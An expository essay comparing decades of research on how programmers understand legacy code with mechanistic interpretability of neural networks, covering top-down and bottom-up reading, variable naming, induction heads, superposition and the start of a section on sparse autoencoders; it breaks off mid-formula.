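# What research on understanding legacy software offers neural network interpretability

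## Why compare a neural network to old software?

Legacy software is old code that people still use although its authors, its documentation or the reasons for its design are partly or wholly lost. Program comprehension is the activity of understanding code, and also the name of the field that studies how people do it. For more than forty years, researchers in this field have watched programmers read other people's code and have built tools to help them. Mechanistic interpretability is a much younger field that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its answers. Its practitioners describe the work as reverse engineering and borrow much of their vocabulary from software. The comparison is useful only if they can also borrow some of the methods, and networks differ greatly from old code in that nobody wrote them.

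### What makes old code expensive to read

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as Java or C. A compiler translates that text into a binary, the machine instructions that a processor runs. A decompiler turns a binary back into readable source code. People who inherit a program usually study it both without running it (static analysis) and while it runs on inputs they have chosen (dynamic analysis).

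A programmer who has the source code may still not know why it was written that way. Suppose a payroll program contains a line that raises pay by three per cent for every employee with the code 7. Any programmer can see what the line does, but not whether it reflects a union agreement still in force or a hasty repair from 1994. Until someone finds out, deleting it is risky.

In *Measuring Program Comprehension* (2018), Xia, Bao and colleagues measured how much of their working time professional developers spend understanding software. They logged what developers at two large Chinese IT companies did on their computers for two weeks, and sorted the hours into navigation, editing, comprehension and other activities. Across 78 developers, seven projects and 3,148 working hours, comprehension took about 58 per cent of the time. The share was significantly higher for products in maintenance than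 for those in development, and higher for junior developers than for senior ones. Earlier estimates used much less data. An estimate of 35 per cent came from ten people doing set tasks, and one of 70 per cent came from 18 people, with three doctoral students supplying over 85 per cent of the data.

The researchers inferred the 58 per cent figure from behaviour, taking signs such as a drifting mouse to mean that someone was reading. The figure also does not describe legacy code in the strict sense, because every project had a team of ten or more and there was usually someone to ask. The share is presumably higher where nobody is left, but the study did not measure that.

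### What is inside a transformer

A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them little by little to reduce the network's errors on a large body of examples, and afterwards they stay fixed. Activations are the numbers that the network computes from the weights for a particular input, so they change from one input to the next.

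Most current language models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the design in a form meant for understanding it rather than for running it fast:

1. The network splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one.
2. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds its result to them. The running total at each token is the residual stream, and it is the only channel through which the layers communicate.
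3. Attention layers alternate with MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron"). Attention layers carry information from one token's position to another. MLP layers work on each position separately.
4. At the end, the network converts the last vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores give the probabilities for the next token.

An attention layer consists of several attention heads that operate in parallel. A head does two things that can be studied apart: it determines which positions to take information from, and it determines what to take. At position *i* it adds this vector to the residual stream:

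W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

Here x_j is the vector at position *j*, and A_ij is the share of its attention that position *i* gives to position *j*. The matrix W_V extracts some of the information in x_j, and W_O determines how the head writes it into the stream at *i*. W_Q and W_K produce the shares by comparing the vectors at the two positions. All four matrices are weights, while the shares A_ij are activations because they change with every input.

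### What the researchers hope to produce

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a neural network into three steps: decomposing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions. Most researchers look for two kinds of parts, features and circuits, an approach that goes back to the 2020 article *Zoom In*. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of neurons. A circuit is a part of the network's computation graph that is thought to carry out one behaviour.

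The best-known circuit completes repeated patterns. After the text "A B A B A", a trained transformer predicts B. An attention head in an early layer copies information about each token into the next position. At the final A, a head in a later layer then attends mostly to positions that follow an earlier A and raises the score of the token there. Elhage and colleagues named the later heads "induction heads" and found them only in models with at least two attention layers, as one would expect if the later head depends on the output of the earlier one.

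Researchers test such an account by removing a component's output (ablation) or replacing it with its value from a run on different text (activation patching), then checking whether the prediction changes as the account implies. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) note in *Mechanistic?* that a complete account would also have to explain how the model identifies the text as a repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to the earlier tokens to predicting B.

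Elhage and colleagues studied toy models with at most two layers and no MLP layers. GPT-3, a large model of the time, had 96 layers. Researchers have since moved on to far larger models, but some have also set more modest goals. In 2022, Neel Nanda, one of the co-authors, talked to Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering software. Nanda reports in *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* that he had assumed such experts try to turn a whole program back into source code. Yona told him that they rarely do, and that they look for the part that matters to them and leave the rest. By July 2025, when the podcast host Rob Wiblin interviewed him, Nanda was running the interpretability team at Google DeepMind and had stopped hoping for full reverse engineering. He thought it would be enough to pick up most of a model's concepts most of the time, with other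 safety techniques to fill the gaps.

### Where the comparison came from

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the comparison with code to a 2015 essay by Chris Olah, who likened networks to programs in a functional language. Olah also coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". The term first appeared publicly in a series of articles that the online journal Distill began in 2020. The contributors proposed to go through the roughly 10,000 neurons of InceptionV1, a vision network, one by one. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah wanted a name that would set this work apart from saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affected a classification and were then losing credibility.

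Within that series, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compared the weights to compiled assembly instructions and the neurons to registers or variables in *Visualizing Weights*. They did so because a single weight means nothing until one knows what the neurons at either end of it represent, just as an instruction that adds two registers means nothing until one knows what the registers hold. Elhage and colleagues extended the comparison to language models at the end of that year.

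Olah published the fullest version of this comparison in June 2022, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. The first two columns below are his, and the third is an added explanation.

| Ordinary software | Neural network | What the pair share |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability | The attempt to recover a readable account |
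| Program binary | Network parameters | Instructions that stay the same from run to run |
| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Network architecture | The machinery that carries out the instructions |
| Program state, memory | Activations of a layer | Working values that change with the input |
| Variable, memory location | Neuron or feature direction | One meaningful item among the working values |

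Olah uses the table to argue that the project is feasible. Nobody can understand a language model by going through its possible inputs, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different texts of only ten tokens. But ordinary programs also have enormous input spaces, and people can understand them because the code is a finite description of what the program does on every input. A network's weights are also a finite description. Olah grants that this description may run to hundreds of billions of numbers, and he expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large and complicated program. He considers the central task to be finding the network's equivalent of variables. Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions and the features overlap, makes this difficult. He thinks modularity would help but matters less.

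The argument rules out one kind of impossibility, but it does not establish that the description has a form people can follow. A compiled operating system has such a form because people originally wrote it that way.

### Training leaves out the source code

Olah makes the same point in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Software engineers start with a goal, write source code to meet it and compile the code into a binary. Training also starts with a goal, the objective that the network has to optimise, but it produces the weights directly, without source code. Olah describes the field's aim as producing something like the missing source code.

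Andrej Karpathy made the comparison differently in his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. He treated a network's training data and architecture as the source code, training as the compiler, and the weights as the binary. On that view, the source code still exists, and anyone who has the dataset can read it.

The comparison of training data to source code fits how people build and maintain networks well. A team that wants to fix a failure often adds examples of it to the data, much as a programmer would edit a source file. The comparison is less helpful for understanding a network. A dataset of labelled photographs records the right answer for each photograph but not a method for finding it, so it is more like a specification or a set of tests. Karpathy concedes that the resulting networks work well and that "it's very hard to tell how".

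The missing stage also makes explanations harder to check. Someone who builds a decompiler can compile a known program, run the decompiler on the binary and compare the result with the original. An ordinary trained network has no original, so even a plausible explanation can be checked only against the network itself. It may still be possible to recover something like source code. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) presents a method that extracts short programs from some trained transformers, in a small language whose operations mirror a transformer's. Unlike the payroll line, though, a weight never had a reason that somebody knew, so its value has to be explained by the training data and the training process.

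### The charge of reinvention

If neural networks are as much like programs as Olah thinks, interpretability researchers have good reason to read existing research on programs. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, complained in 2023 that the part of the field concerned with AI safety reads too little of this work, and that it reinvents or renames what others have already done. For example, he regards proposing an algorithm that a network might be running as very close to program synthesis (generating a program automatically from a specification or from examples) and to translation between programming languages. Textbooks in both fields explain why the problem gets so hard at scale. He also considers superposition largely the same problem that other machine-learning researchers had studied for years as "entanglement". He thinks this neglect leads to duplicated effort and to methods that work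 only on toy problems.

He was not alone. Saphra and Wiegreffe collected public remarks by natural language processing researchers, who had been analysing the insides of language models since about 2016 and saw newcomers "reinvent" or "rediscover" their tools. They explain that the newcomers had started in computer vision, where analysing circuits really was new. When the newcomers switched to language models, they were continuing other people's work, which many of them did not know existed.

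One reader replied to Casper that different groups often work on the same idea under different names, and that the difference in perspective can be productive. The reader argued that anyone alleging reinvention should cite an earlier paper with the same experiments and findings. The reader also said Casper had overlooked the reverse engineering of binaries, which Olah and Nanda had both written about. Casper answered that their posts drew analogies but supplied no methods.

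The reply is partly convincing on superposition, because work can share a theme without sharing a result. On software, Casper was right about the posts in question. Olah's post is an informal essay on intuitions, and he says in his talk that he does not know much about reverse engineering normal software. Nanda's post is a set of notes from one call. Casper's own examples come from program synthesis and machine learning, and do not include research on how people understand programs.

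His answer does suggest a standard. A working analogue is a method that answers the same question about a network as its software original answers about code, with evidence that its answers are right. A similar procedure is not enough. A debugger can show a programmer that the variable `balance` holds 40 at a certain moment. A tool that prints a network's activations also shows numbers at a certain moment, but without a name like `balance` to tell the reader what they stand for. A tool that attaches a plausible label to each number answers the right question but still falls short until someone has tested the labels. The Distill series went further than labelling with one family of neurons in InceptionV1, the curve detectors, by working out their algorithm from the weights and then building an artificial version of it from scratch. The definition requires evidence of this kind, and each verdict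 in the following sections is based on the same test.

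## How do experts read unfamiliar code, and can a network be read that way?

Experienced programmers rarely read an unfamiliar program from the first line to the last. Between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, psychologists and computer scientists built several models of how they read instead. *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution* (von Mayrhauser and Vans, 1995) compares six of them. The models differ mainly in whether a reader starts with a guess about the whole program or with its individual statements.

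### Top-down and bottom-up reading

Ruven Brooks argued in 1983 that people read from the top down. Suppose someone has to maintain a program for a warehouse. On Brooks's account, the reading goes as follows:

1. The reader forms a general hypothesis from the program's name, its documentation or experience of similar programs: it keeps track of stock.
2. This hypothesis implies more specific ones. There should be a record of quantities, for instance, and a routine that reduces them after a sale.
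3. The reader searches the code for beacons, which are telltale patterns that suggest what a piece of code does. Two values changing places inside a loop are a beacon for sorting.
4. The search confirms, refines or refutes the hypotheses. One can fail because no code matches it, because the same code fits a rival hypothesis equally well, or because some of the code remains unexplained.

The reader has finished when a complete hierarchy of hypotheses connects the program's purpose to its code. Brooks saw this as reconstructing the knowledge the original developer used, which for a stock program includes some accounting as well as the programming language.

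*Syntactic/Semantic Interactions in Programmer Behavior* (Shneiderman and Mayer, 1979) had described the opposite route. The reader groups a few statements into a chunk and labels it, and the label then stands for the details in working memory. Labelled chunks combine into larger ones. In an operating system, a reader might first recognise some pointers and data as a queue of waiting jobs. The queue and the code that runs each job for a fixed time and then removes it make up a scheduler, which is part of a larger chunk that manages all the running processes.

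Pennington (1986), in *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs*, also described reading from the bottom up. Programmers who meet entirely new code first build a picture of its control flow, the order in which statements run and repeat, and usually work out its real-world meaning later. For example, they first read `pcboards = pcboards - sold` as a subtraction and later understand that it reduces the inventory by the number of circuit boards sold.

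In von Mayrhauser and Vans's integrated model, readers switch between top-down and bottom-up reading. Someone reading code line by line may notice a beacon for sorting, guess what the program is sorting and look for confirmation, then return to reading line by line when a section makes no sense. Siegmund, in *Program Comprehension*, adds that programmers work from the top down where they can, because it is faster, and read statement by statement where they lack the knowledge to guess. She also describes von Mayrhauser and Vans's study of developers who thought aloud while maintaining a system of more than 40,000 lines. Most of the other evidence comes from much shorter programs, about 200 lines long in Pennington's case.

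### What experts lose when code breaks convention

Top-down reading depends on knowing what code usually looks like. Soloway and Ehrlich, in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, divide this knowledge into two kinds. Programming plans are stock ways of doing common jobs, such as keeping a running total. Rules of discourse are conventions for combining plans, such as leaving out code that never runs.

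Readers can recall a plan from very little evidence. In an experiment Détienne describes in *Expert Programming Knowledge*, she showed experienced programmers a Pascal program one instruction at a time and asked what they expected in the rest of it. They inferred from the line `I := 1` that `I` was a counter and that `I := I + 1` would follow.

Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold (1983), in *Reading A Program Is Like Reading A Story (Well, Almost)*, tested what happens when such expectations are wrong. They wrote two versions of a short program that averages a list of numbers. The user types 99999 to end the list, and this number must not affect the average. The conventional version adds a number to the total only if it is not 99999. The unconventional version adds every number, including the final 99999, and compensates by starting the total at -99999 instead of 0. They then deleted the line that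 sets the counter's starting value and asked programmers to fill it in, without telling them what the program was for. The right answer is `Count := 0` in the conventional version and `Count := -1` in the unconventional one, because its loop also counts the 99999.

Of the 47 people who saw the conventional version, 37 answered correctly. Only three of the 44 who saw the unconventional version did, even though the line just above the gap read `Sum := -99999`. Those three took 3.98 minutes on average, compared with 2.26 minutes for correct answers on the conventional version, but three people are too few for the times to mean much. Standard measures of complexity, such as the number of lines, had predicted that the unconventional version would be easier because it is shorter.

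All the participants were "advanced" programmers, which meant only that they had at least reached the end of a second semester of programming, and there were no novices to compare them with. Soloway and Ehrlich added novices in 1984. Détienne reports that the experts did better overall but that their scores fell further than the novices' when the code was unconventional. When the experts made mistakes, they tended to supply the line that would have been right in a conventional program. Language models that read code have a similar habit. Siegmund summarises a related memory task in which experts were as slow as beginners once the code broke conventions.

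Experts can sometimes recover from a misleading cue if another convention suggests the right answer. In *Tacit Programming Knowledge*, Soloway and Ehrlich (1982) used a program that prints ten square roots and makes the number `N` positive whenever it is negative. The line that gives `N` its next value is missing. An experienced reader infers that the value comes from the user, because checking for negative numbers would be pointless if there could not be any. The researchers then added an earlier line that sets `N` to 0, which suggests that the program calculates the values itself. Significantly fewer novices then answered that `N` comes from the user. The advanced programmers mostly still gave that answer, but they took longer than the novices, although they had been faster on the original program.

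Later work supports this general account. In *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?* (2013), programmers predicted the output of short Python programs. Experience usually helped, but it could hurt when related lines broke one of their assumptions. *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity* (2024) measured readers' brain responses when their eyes landed on confusing code. These were very similar to responses to unexpected but plausible words in ordinary text.

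### How much to read

Nobody can read a large program in full, so a reader also has to decide what to skip. In *Mental Models and Software Maintenance* (1987), Littman, Pinto and colleagues watched experienced programmers modify a short program. Some traced through all of it before changing anything, and others read only the parts that seemed relevant. Those who traced the whole program learned how its parts affected one another and modified it successfully, while the others missed interactions and failed.

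Koenemann and Robertson (1991) gave experts a more complex Pascal program to modify, and these experts read only as needed. They studied code from the bottom up only if it was directly relevant or if they had no hypothesis that worked. The two results are compatible. Systematic reading is safer when the program is small enough to allow it. Readers of a larger program have to be selective and accept that they may miss an interaction, especially where the code for one plan is scattered across several places.

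Reverse engineers face the same choice with less information, because a binary has usually lost its comments and most of its names. For *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2020), Votipka, Rabin and colleagues interviewed 16 reverse engineers and had them demonstrate how they worked. The paper describes three phases: getting an overview of the program, scanning promising parts for beacons, and running focused experiments on the few that matter. Reverse engineers mostly use static analysis in the first two phases and run the program mainly in the third.

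Itay Yona's advice, in Nanda's notes from their call, differs from this mainly in the order. Yona first runs a program on many inputs to get a feel for it. He then forms hypotheses about how it works inside and looks for inputs that would distinguish between them. Next he tries to find the relevant part of the file, often by starting where the program interacts with the outside world. To find the code that checks a serial number, for example, he sets the debugger to stop wherever the program can open a pop-up window, enters a wrong number and sees where the program stops. The chain of function calls at that moment leads back to the check. He thinks individual instructions are worth reading only after this, and in his experience experts wait until then, while beginners get lost in details.

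Nanda found this mindset close to his own and turned it into a procedure for networks. Researchers would train a toy model to perform the behaviour they care about, work out how it does so, extract a recognisable pattern, and scan a real network for that pattern. He described a match as non-rigorous evidence, and said he had "no idea" whether expert intuition would transfer. He thought the field was still mostly building intuitions through detailed work on small systems. He also worried that reverse engineers already know the standard formats in which programs store inputs such as images, whereas finding out how a network represents anything takes a lot of work.

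Magin, a security specialist who had spent three years on automated reverse engineering, replied that Yona's account left out the tools. Programs such as IDA, Ghidra and Binary Ninja may analyse a binary for hours before a human looks at it. They work out which instructions can follow which, where data flows and what types of values the code handles, and they present much of the result as something close to C. Experts can guess and skip because the tools have done the tedious work, and they can return to the raw instructions at any point. Magin thought the methods of automated analysis mattered more for interpretability than the habits of human experts. He suggested that a network's computation graph might correspond to an intermediate stage of this process, where the next step is to replace familiar patterns in the graph with single, larger units.

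Magin's point implies that researchers who tried to copy Yona's style on raw weights would be copying the last stage of a process whose earlier stages took decades to become automatic. The toy-model procedure is more realistic in this respect because researchers begin with the slow work and develop recognition through it.

### Induction heads as beacons

Magin named induction heads as a possible first example of such a larger unit, and they are the best candidate for a beacon in a transformer. They rely on an earlier head that copies information about each token into the next position. For example, "Tim Varga" might appear once in a text and "Tim" again later, with each name a single token. The position of "Varga" then also carries the information that the previous token was "Tim". At the second "Tim", the induction head's matrices W_Q and W_K therefore produce a strong match at "Varga",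 and most of the head's attention goes there. Its matrices W_V and W_O then copy "Varga" and raise its score as the next token.

A simple test for induction heads uses a sequence of T random tokens, repeated once. Because the tokens are random, only the repetition makes the second copy predictable. An induction head at position *i* in the second copy should attend to position *i* − T + 1, just after the earlier occurrence of the same token. The average attention weight A_{i, i−T+1} over the second copy measures how strongly a head shows this pattern, from 0 to 1. Researchers can also check whether the head raises the score of the token it attends to.

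Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for induction heads in transformers of many sizes at successive stages of training. The heads appeared in all the models with more than one layer, within a short period early in training. During the same period, the models abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict later text. Ablation confirmed that the heads contributed to this ability in small models, but the evidence for large models was only a correlation.

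Other parts of networks recur much less reliably. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of a small language model that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Between 1 and 5 per cent of the neurons had close counterparts in the other copies. These neurons were usually easy to interpret, which suggests that recurrence and readability go together and that most neurons lack both.

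In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied small networks that had learned to combine mathematical operations, such as two reorderings of a list. They concluded that all the networks used building blocks from one family, but that which ones each network used was largely a matter of chance. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) reverse engineered networks trained on the same kind of problem and described a different algorithm. If two careful teams can disagree about networks this small, a familiar-looking pattern in a large network is weak evidence on its own of how that network works.

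Even the induction head is a less informative beacon than it first seemed. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ablated heads in a range of language models to see which ones the models need to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Performance depended mainly on a different type, "function vector" heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, especially in larger models. Many of these heads had behaved as induction heads earlier in training. The repeated-sequence test is still a good way to find out what a head does with repeated text, but it does not establish what the head contributes to the model's other abilities.

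Yona's example of a beacon shows how to handle this. Decompressing an image takes many floating-point multiplications, which are rare in most other code. If the code that handles incoming images calls a block full of them, that block is very probably a decompressor. The call from the image code would be weak evidence by itself. The inference is strong because both clues support it and because Yona already knows how rare the multiplications are elsewhere. For most patterns in networks, nobody yet has comparable figures on how often they occur and how often they have a function other than the expected one.

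### Reading code that has no author

A deeper obstacle is that a trained network has no programmer whose thinking a reader could reconstruct. Yona advises reverse engineers to get into the mindset of the programmer who wrote the code and ask which of several reasonable designs that person would have chosen. Brooks's model likewise has the reader recover what the developer knew.

Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, gave the classic account of what a program's author knows in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that programming is primarily building a "theory", an understanding of the problem and of how the program deals with it, and only secondarily producing text. People who have the theory can explain why each part is as it is and see how to fit in a new requirement. Naur described a team that wanted to extend another team's compiler. Although the team had the code, full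 documentation and the original authors' advice, several of its proposals ignored facilities that the design already provided and added patches that would have spoiled that design. The original authors saw the problem at once and suggested simple alternatives. Naur concluded that nobody can rebuild a program's theory from its documents alone.

This is too pessimistic about what readers can achieve. Maintainers do change old programs successfully, and reverse engineers find what they are looking for without meeting the original programmers. But Naur is persuasive about what is hardest to recover. Stanley Letovsky, whose model is among the six that von Mayrhauser and Vans compare, sorted programmers' guesses into those about *what* something is, *how* the program achieves a goal, and *why* it is designed that way. Reading the code can answer many what and how questions but often not why, as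 with the payroll line, and a weight has no design reason behind it to recover.

The lack of an author also undermines the inferences that make top-down reading fast. In the square-root program, the expert assumes that the author would not have included a pointless check. A reader cannot assume this about a trained network, where a component that contributes nothing may survive because it does no harm. Another of Soloway and Ehrlich's rules is that code should not do double duty in a way that is hard to notice. Networks break this rule all the time because of superposition. A network is more like the program that starts its total at -99999 than the conventional one, because its calculation works but nobody arranged it for a reader.

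One reply is that code can have regular patterns even if nobody wrote it with readers in mind. A compiler also fills binaries with instructions that no programmer chose individually, and reverse engineers learn to recognise the patterns it produces. Yona described a harder case, a binary taken from a router, where the analyst may not know the language, the operating system or even the type of processor. The analyst can still reason from what any such machine must do, such as run loops and move data in and out of memory.

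The same kind of reasoning works on transformers. If a prediction depends on an earlier word, some attention head must have carried that information to the current position, because MLP layers cannot. Training adds other regularities. Text is full of repeated names and phrases, and a network that learns to copy them makes fewer errors. This is a kind of explanation for why induction heads exist, although it refers to the data and the objective rather than anyone's intentions.

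This reply justifies looking for recurring patterns, but regularity does not guarantee that a pattern will be readable. Programmers adopted their conventions partly so that others could follow the code, whereas training favors whatever reduces the network's errors, and the result can be both regular and strange. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines a small transformer that had learned to add numbers on a clock-like scale, where the count returns to zero after a maximum. The network turned the numbers into sines and cosines and combined them as if it were adding angles. Hardly any programmer would write addition this way, so nobody reading from the top down would have thought to look for it. The researchers found it by closely studying the weights and activations.

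At present, the bottom-up half of the integrated model transfers to networks better than the top-down half. Induction heads come close to a working analogue of a beacon, if the claim is limited to how a head treats repeated text. Researchers can use most other motifs to decide where to look first, but each new match needs its own test. Recognising a familiar plan can mislead, as it did the 41 programmers who filled in the wrong starting value.

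## What takes the place of variables and their names?

The programmer who wrote `pcboards = pcboards - sold` helped readers by dividing the computer's memory into separate quantities, here the number of circuit boards in stock and the number sold, and by naming them. Compilation usually removes the names, but a decompiler can often work out from the machine instructions how the memory was divided. Training a neural network produces no names, and it is uncertain whether it produces separate quantities.

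### Why the division comes first

Olah argues that people can understand a program only because its memory is divided into variables. Memory is one long list of bits, and the number of possible states grows exponentially with its length. Ten bytes have 2^80 possible states, or about 10^24, and nobody can learn what each one means. If each byte is a separate variable, the reader only has to learn what each of the ten variables stands for and what its 256 values mean. A layer's activations are also a long list of numbers, so they present the same problem.

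Olah compares two badly written programs. One is a single enormous function, which he thinks might be difficult to understand. In the other, memory does not divide into variables with coherent meanings, and he finds the thought of reading it "terrifying". This is why he gives features priority over modules.

Reverse engineers also have to find the variables, but they have more evidence to work with. A compiler may move one variable between several locations, or use one location for several variables at different times. But each instruction reads and writes particular locations of a particular size, which is strong evidence of where one variable ends and the next begins. Olah adds that processors operate on whole bytes, which encourages programs to keep related bits together. He sees a partial parallel in networks, where the activation function in many layers acts on each neuron separately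 and so encourages features to line up with single neurons. Still, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A network's connections are also less informative than machine instructions, because a neuron in an MLP layer normally reads from every dimension of its input.

The argument shows what a human reader needs, but not that networks contain it. Olah admits he finds it hard even to define a feature. If any function of the input counted as one, an arbitrary mixture of "car" and "cat" would be as good a feature as "car". He wants a definition that excludes such mixtures but allows features that humans have no concept for.

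### How much names help

Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues, in *Effective Identifier Names for Comprehension and Memory*, showed each of 128 programmers up to twelve short functions without comments. Each function had three versions that differed only in the names. In a function that finds prime numbers, for example, one variable was named `isPrimeNumber`, `isPriNum` or `pn`. Participants read the code for a minute or two and then described its purpose from memory, and two of the researchers rated the descriptions from 0 to 5. The average rating was 3.91 for full words, 3.72 for abbreviations and 3.10 for single letters or initials, and the difference between full words and abbreviations was not significant. Full words did not help with quicksort, a textbook sorting algorithm, apparently because people recognised its structure.

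In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt timed 72 professional C# developers as they looked for defects in 15-line functions. The developers were 19 per cent faster on average with full words than with abbreviations or single letters, which did not differ significantly from each other. The two experiments had different results for abbreviations, perhaps because Lawrie and colleagues mostly used familiar ones, such as `cnt` for "count", whereas Hofmeister and colleagues produced most of theirs by a rule that turned `request` into `rqs`. An abbreviation probably helps only if readers can still tell which word it stands for.

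These benefits are modest. Wilson (2021), in *Abbreviated vs. Full-Word Identifier Names*, compares the 19 per cent with two other studies from 2017 that found no difference, and concludes that the choice between abbreviations and full words is probably not worth worrying about. Schankin, Berger and Holt, in *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve*, report that 88 Java developers found defects about 14 per cent faster with more descriptive names. The names clearly helped the more experienced developers but not the less experienced ones. The benefit disappeared when the defect was a syntax error, which people can find without understanding the code.

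All these experiments compare more and less informative versions of accurate names. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson also came across misleading names, by accident. They hid the names of six methods (functions) from widely used Java libraries and asked nine professional developers what the methods did. For each method, some developers saw the original variable names, while the others first saw `a`, `b`, `c` and so on, then received the real names in two stages.

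In three of the methods, the original names helped a lot. One of these methods reverses part of an array. Developers who had the names from the start took 2.5 to 8 minutes to understand it, while the others took 7 to 19. In two other methods, the original names made understanding harder. One replaces individual characters in a text, and its inputs include `searchChars` and `replaceChars`. Two of the four developers who saw these names from the start thought the method was an ordinary search and replace, which swaps one whole string for another, and didn't change their answer. Everyone who began with single-letter names got it right. The other method has an integer called `targetSting`, which would be the wrong name even if it were spelled `targetString`. One developer who saw this name from the start gave up after 21 minutes and another gave a wrong answer, while everyone who began with single-letter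 names was right.

The groups are too small to show how often names mislead. But the code came from popular libraries, and the researchers had not noticed the bad names when they chose the methods. The result also fits the experiments on unconventional code, in which a familiar cue led experts to the wrong answer. A reader who sees a plausible name may not trace what the code does with the variable, as they would have to if it were called `a`. A label such as "deception" on a network's feature can lead readers to take the same shortcut.

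### From names to concepts

Good names connect a program to things outside it. *The Concept Assignment Problem in Program Understanding* (Biggerstaff, Mitbander and Webster, 1993) describes the difficulty of restoring this connection. A person who understands a booking program can say that it "reserves an airline seat", but the code only tests values and calls functions, and nothing in the rules of the programming language refers to aeroplanes. The concept assignment problem is to discover such human concepts and match each one to the code that implements it.

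Biggerstaff and colleagues contrast these with programming concepts, such as sorting or numerical integration. A tool can often recognise a sort from its structure alone, because the pattern of operations more or less defines it. No algorithm can reliably infer from a program's arithmetic alone that it deals with airline seats. A reader has to guess from several weak clues and grow more confident as the clues accumulate.

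Their main example is a group of variable declarations, set apart by blank lines, from a system that runs several programs at once. The names include `brkpts`, `brkat` and `nbrkpts`. Someone who knows debuggers will suspect that these concern breakpoints, the places where a debugger pauses a program. To set one, a debugger typically saves the original instruction and puts an interrupt in its place. It restores the instruction later. The reader therefore expects to find one function that saves instructions and another that restores them. Finding functions that use these variables in the expected way supports the guess about the variables, which in turn supports the guess about the functions.

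Networks provide few of these clues. They have no comments, blank lines or suggestive names, and the connections between parts are much denser than the calls between functions. Language models do have the advantage that their inputs are ordinary text, so researchers can find the passages that activate a feature most strongly and look for what they have in common.

Tools can now learn to make such guesses for decompiled code. In 2019, Lacomis, Yin and colleagues presented DIRE, a neural network that suggests names for variables that a decompiler can only label `v1`, `v2` and so on. They compiled a large collection of open-source C programs, decompiled the binaries and trained the network to restore the names in the original source. It recovered the exact original name up to 74.3 per cent of the time. DIRTY, which Chen, Lacomis and colleagues presented in 2022, also suggests types, such as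 whole number or text. On a different collection of programs, it recovered 66.4 per cent of the names and 75.8 per cent of the types.

These rates are surprisingly high, since different developers are unlikely to choose exactly the same name for the same variable, according to a study cited in *Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?* (2021). They are high partly because open-source projects copy code from one another, and DIRE did much worse on functions that were not in its training data. The test also measures only whether a tool reproduces what the programmer wrote, including misspellings such as `targetSting`. Still, it checks the tool's output against an independent answer, which an ordinary trained network does not have.

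### Superposition

Before anyone can name a network's variables, they have to find them. The difficulty is easiest to see in a layer with only two neurons that has to represent three features: French text, computer code and recipes. The network can assign each feature a direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two:

- French = (1, 0)
- code = (−0.5, 0.87)
- recipe = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer can measure how strongly a feature is present by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction, which means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so a feature that is active at strength 1 gives a dot product of 1 with its own direction and −0.5 with each of the other two.

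| Active features | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | French reading | Code reading | Recipe reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Code | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Recipe | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| French and code | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither neuron is a variable, because neuron 1 has the same value for code and for recipes, and neuron 2 responds to both in opposite directions. But the network can still use the three features. If it replaces negative readings with zero, as a common activation function does, only the correct reading remains in each of the first three rows. The scheme fails when features occur together. French text that contains code gives two readings of half the proper strength, and all three features together cancel out. Superposition therefore works well only if features are rarely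 active at the same time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) found that small networks learn arrangements like this triangle when their features are sparse enough.

C programmers sometimes save memory too, by using a "union" to store two variables in the same location. The program can use only one of them at a time, and reading the wrong one gives nonsense. Superposition lets several features share the same neurons at once, but this introduces a small error into each reading. Standard methods for recovering variables from binaries are not designed for this kind of storage.

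### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo superposition. It receives an activation vector *h* and rewrites it in terms of a large dictionary of candidate features, most of which have to stay at zero. The usual version works as follows:

f = ReLU(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · f + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ_i f_i

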